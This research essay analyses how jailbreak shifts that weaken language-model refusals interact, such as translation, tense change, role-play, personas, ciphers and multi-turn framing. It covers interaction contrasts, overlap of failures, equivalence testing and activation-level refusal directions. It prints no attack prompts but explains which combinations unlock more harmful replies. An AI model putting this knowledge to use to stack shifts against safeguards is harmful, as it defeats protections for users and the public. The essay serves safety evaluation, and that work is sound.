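Suppose a model refuses 100 plain requests but answers 30 of them under shift A and 40 under shift B. If the failures are unrelated, it should answer about 12 under both. The real overlap could be anything from 0 to 30 without changing either rate. The table is based on the assumption that no shift ever restores a refusal.

| Requests that A and B each unlock alone | Requests that only the combination unlocks | Combined rate | Contrast in points |
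|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 58% | −12 |
| 30 | 0 | 40% | −30 |
| 12 | 12 | 70% | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 70% | 0 |

The contrast is the second column minus the first. If an evaluator publishes only the four rates 0%, 30%, 40% and 70%, readers can't tell which of three rows they describe. In one row, no request fails under both single shifts. In another, the overlap is what chance predicts, and in the last, B unlocks every request that A unlocks. The 58% row has a contrast of −12 percentage points, even though its failures are unrelated and the shifts have no joint effect on any request.

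When no shift restores a refusal, a positive contrast means that some requests fail only under the combination. Such requests can also occur when the contrast is zero, as in the last two rows of the table, which have 12 and 30 of them.

An evaluator needs results for each request to measure overlap, but can sometimes estimate it from published totals. Maple and colleagues report the share of requests that at least one of three persuasive framings unlocked. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 48%, 75% and 88% after one, two and three rounds, compared with the 49%, 79% and 93% expected if the framings failed independently of one another. On Qwen3-0.6B, they were 66%, 88% and 93%, compared with an expected 68%, 92% and 96%. So the framings unlocked the same requests about as often as chance predicts, or slightly more often.

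*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi et al., 2024) tested models of that period on about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages and reported how often a model's replies to the same prompt were equally safe in two languages. If a and b are the unsafe rates in the two languages and m is the share of prompts where the verdicts differ, the share of prompts with unsafe replies in both languages is (a + b − m)/2.

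| Model | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in German | Verdicts differ | Unsafe in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 3.2% | 1.9% | about 1.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 2.4% | 2.9% | 5.3% | about 0% |

The last column is approximate because the unsafe rates appear to be averages over categories, not prompts. Still, the models have almost the same unsafe rates but very different overlap. About four fifths of GPT-4o's English failures were also failures in German, while QwQ's English and German failures hardly overlapped.

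Neither result settles much about language by itself. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 26% of propaganda requests in English and 38% in German, compared with averages of about 1.5% and 2% in the other categories. Any two shifts that don't change the topic will tend to share failures like these. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has the same problem when it measures shared errors between different models. Its correction for chance assumes that a model is equally likely to err on every question, so differences in question difficulty still add to the measured overlap. Comparing requests within one topic would help.

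Randomness has the opposite effect and reduces the overlap between failures. Friedrich and colleagues sampled the replies, and a model that fails at random will fail on different prompts each time, even in one language. Running the same shift twice is a useful control. If only half of the failures recur on the second run, about half is the most overlap one could expect with any other shift.

### Repairing one weakness and testing the other

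To test directly whether two shifts work through separate mechanisms, researchers could train a model to refuse harmful requests in the past tense, for example, and then measure whether it also refuses more harmful requests in Hausa. The test also needs harmless requests, because a model that has learned to refuse everything would seem to have a shared mechanism for both shifts.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) ran a version of this test inside four older open models. For each kind of jailbreak, they averaged the difference in internal activity between disguised and plain versions of the same requests. They then subtracted this difference while the model processed other jailbreaks that had worked. Each subtraction cut the average success rate from 100% to below 14%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it between 57% and 71%.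 Differences computed from competing-objectives prompts also reduced the success of mismatched-generalization prompts, and vice versa.

This finding suggests a common route, but other evidence suggests different ones. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained detectors on the internal activity caused by nine kinds of jailbreak and tested them on a tenth kind. Their average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. Both findings could be right if different prompts act through different early steps but weaken refusal at the same last step.

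The word "orthogonal" is especially risky here, because directions at right angles can still affect each other. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found two directions at right angles in a model's internal activity that each controlled refusal, yet removing one still weakened the other in later layers. They then searched for directions that stay unchanged when the others are removed, and found several. Removing more of these from Gemma 2 2B made attacks more successful, which they count as evidence of separate mechanisms. Additive gains alone would not have been enough, but the result is some evidence, mainly because removing several ordinary refusal directions together didn't have this effect.

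### Three models that satisfy one claim each

A hypothetical model scores how harmful each request seems and refuses if the score is above 20. The scores of 100 requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Two shifts soften the wording in different ways, and each lowers the score by 10. The unsafe-response rate is 20% with neither shift, 30% with either one alone and 40% with both, so the effects add exactly. But the shifts share a mechanism, and each one alone makes the model answer the same ten extra requests.

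In another model, refusal depends on the sum of two signals, one for harmful content and one for the form of a command. Translation weakens the harm signal and a change of tense weakens the command signal, each by one standard deviation of the sum. Repairing the harm signal in the other language would not undo the effect of tense. If the sums follow a bell curve centred two standard deviations above the refusal threshold, the model complies with 2.3% of requests under neither shift, 15.9% under either shift alone and 50.0% under both. The contrast is +20.5 points because, as in the log-odds example, both causes act on the same threshold. Each shift alone unlocks the same requests, those closest to the threshold.

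Suppose instead that every request has the same sum, two standard deviations above the threshold, and that the bell curve comes from random variation between replies. Each shift weakens the harm signal by one standard deviation. The failure rates are again 2.3% with no shift, 15.9% with either shift alone and 50.0% with both, but failures under one shift don't predict failures under the other, even though both shifts act through the same mechanism.

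| Imagined model | Effects add in points | Failures are unrelated | Mechanisms are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread scores, one signal | Yes | No | No |
| Bell curve across requests, two signals | No | No | Yes |
| Identical requests, random replies, one signal | No | Yes | No |

The last two models have the same rate in every cell. More data on those rates could never tell them apart.

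### Contrasts near zero

A contrast near zero is weak evidence of independence when its standard error is 10 points or more. Gemini 3 Pro's contrast for Hausa and the future tense was 0.0 with a standard error of 12.3, which gives a 95% interval from −24 to +24. That interval would contain all the super-additive contrasts for five-turn conversations in other languages, which averaged +5 to +12 points.

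An equivalence test asks whether the data exclude every contrast large enough to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses the largest effect that would be negligible, say 10 points either way. One test then asks whether the data reject a true effect above +10, and the other whether they reject one below −10. If both do so at the 5% level, the effect counts as negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −10 and +10:

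|contrast| + 1.645 × standard error < 10 points

A standard error above 6.1 points therefore can't pass, even if the estimate is exactly zero.

In an earlier result, the contrast for several turns and ciphered replies was +0.7 points with a standard error of about 6. Its 90% interval runs from −9.2 to +10.6, so it narrowly fails the test. In another, ChatGPT's average contrast for role-play and translation was −0.7 points with a standard error of just under 4. Its interval runs from about −7 to +6, so it passes, but only as an average over nine languages and in percentage points. The contrast for Bengali alone was −16.5 points, and the contrasts in log-odds were clearly negative.

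An evaluator can plan for this. If the true contrast is zero, the number of requests per cell for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells] / bound²

For rates of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%, the required sample size per condition is about 530 for a bound of 10 points and about 2,100 for a bound of 5 points.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the bounds in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. Tomek and colleagues give an example from pharmacology, where two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of the two lies between 0.80 and 1.25. There is no such convention for refusals, and a bound of 10 points would be far too wide for a model that answers 1% of harmful requests. A 1-point bound would make more sense, but testing against it would take about 3,400 requests per cell at rates between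 0.5% and 1.5%.

Showing that a whole list of axes is additive is even harder. Five axes form ten pairs, and all ten have to pass. If each pair has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all ten pass only about one time in nine.

### What internal evidence adds

Chowdhury and colleagues (August 2026) measured how differently models represent harmful and harmless versions of the same request. When role-play overcame a refusal, 75% to 80% of the usual difference remained at the request, but only 9% to 14% remained where the reply begins. Reversing the internal changes associated with the role-play scenario reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. In Llama, the scenario and the suffix had their largest effects at different sites, even though their effects on behavior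 interact strongly. Tests of whether the sites depend on one another were inconclusive, so it is still unclear whether reversing the scenario's changes would leave the suffix's effect unchanged. The study covers only English.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, November 2026) comes closer to testing role-play and language together. It measured the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's default assistant state from its role-playing states in 31 languages. Similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, where 1 means identical, and two English measurements had a similarity of 0.97. In rarer languages the default state was also closer to role-play, so a smaller push might be enough to reach role-play. That would predict a super-additive effect, but every prompt in the paper's test of harmful answers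 already contained role-play, so the interaction can't be calculated. Pushing the model away from the assistant state along a language's own direction gave only 2.1 points more harmful assistance than using the English direction. Results from smaller models point away from a super-additive effect. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refused adversarial prompts 28 and 41 points more often in Bengali than in English, perhaps because they followed long role-play instructions less well in Bengali.

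### What a taxonomy's author may claim

A taxonomy can keep two axes that interact. It should list their combination as a separate test, because the rates under each shift alone don't predict the rate under both, at least on the stated scale and for the models and settings tested. If the interaction contrast is positive in percentage points, and neither shift makes a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, then some requests fail only under both shifts. An interaction doesn't show that the shifts share a mechanism, since two separate causes can interact at a single threshold.

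Researchers who find no interaction, and whose result passes an equivalence test, can write, for example, "in this model, the effects of Swahili and this persona add to within 5 percentage points". That justifies predicting the combined rate from the single rates in that model, but not calling the mechanisms separate or assuming that a repair for one shift will leave the other weakness in place. Those claims require the repair test, and a claim that the failures are unrelated requires results for each request. If the interval is too wide to pass the equivalence test, researchers should describe the axes as separately variable and the interaction as unknown.
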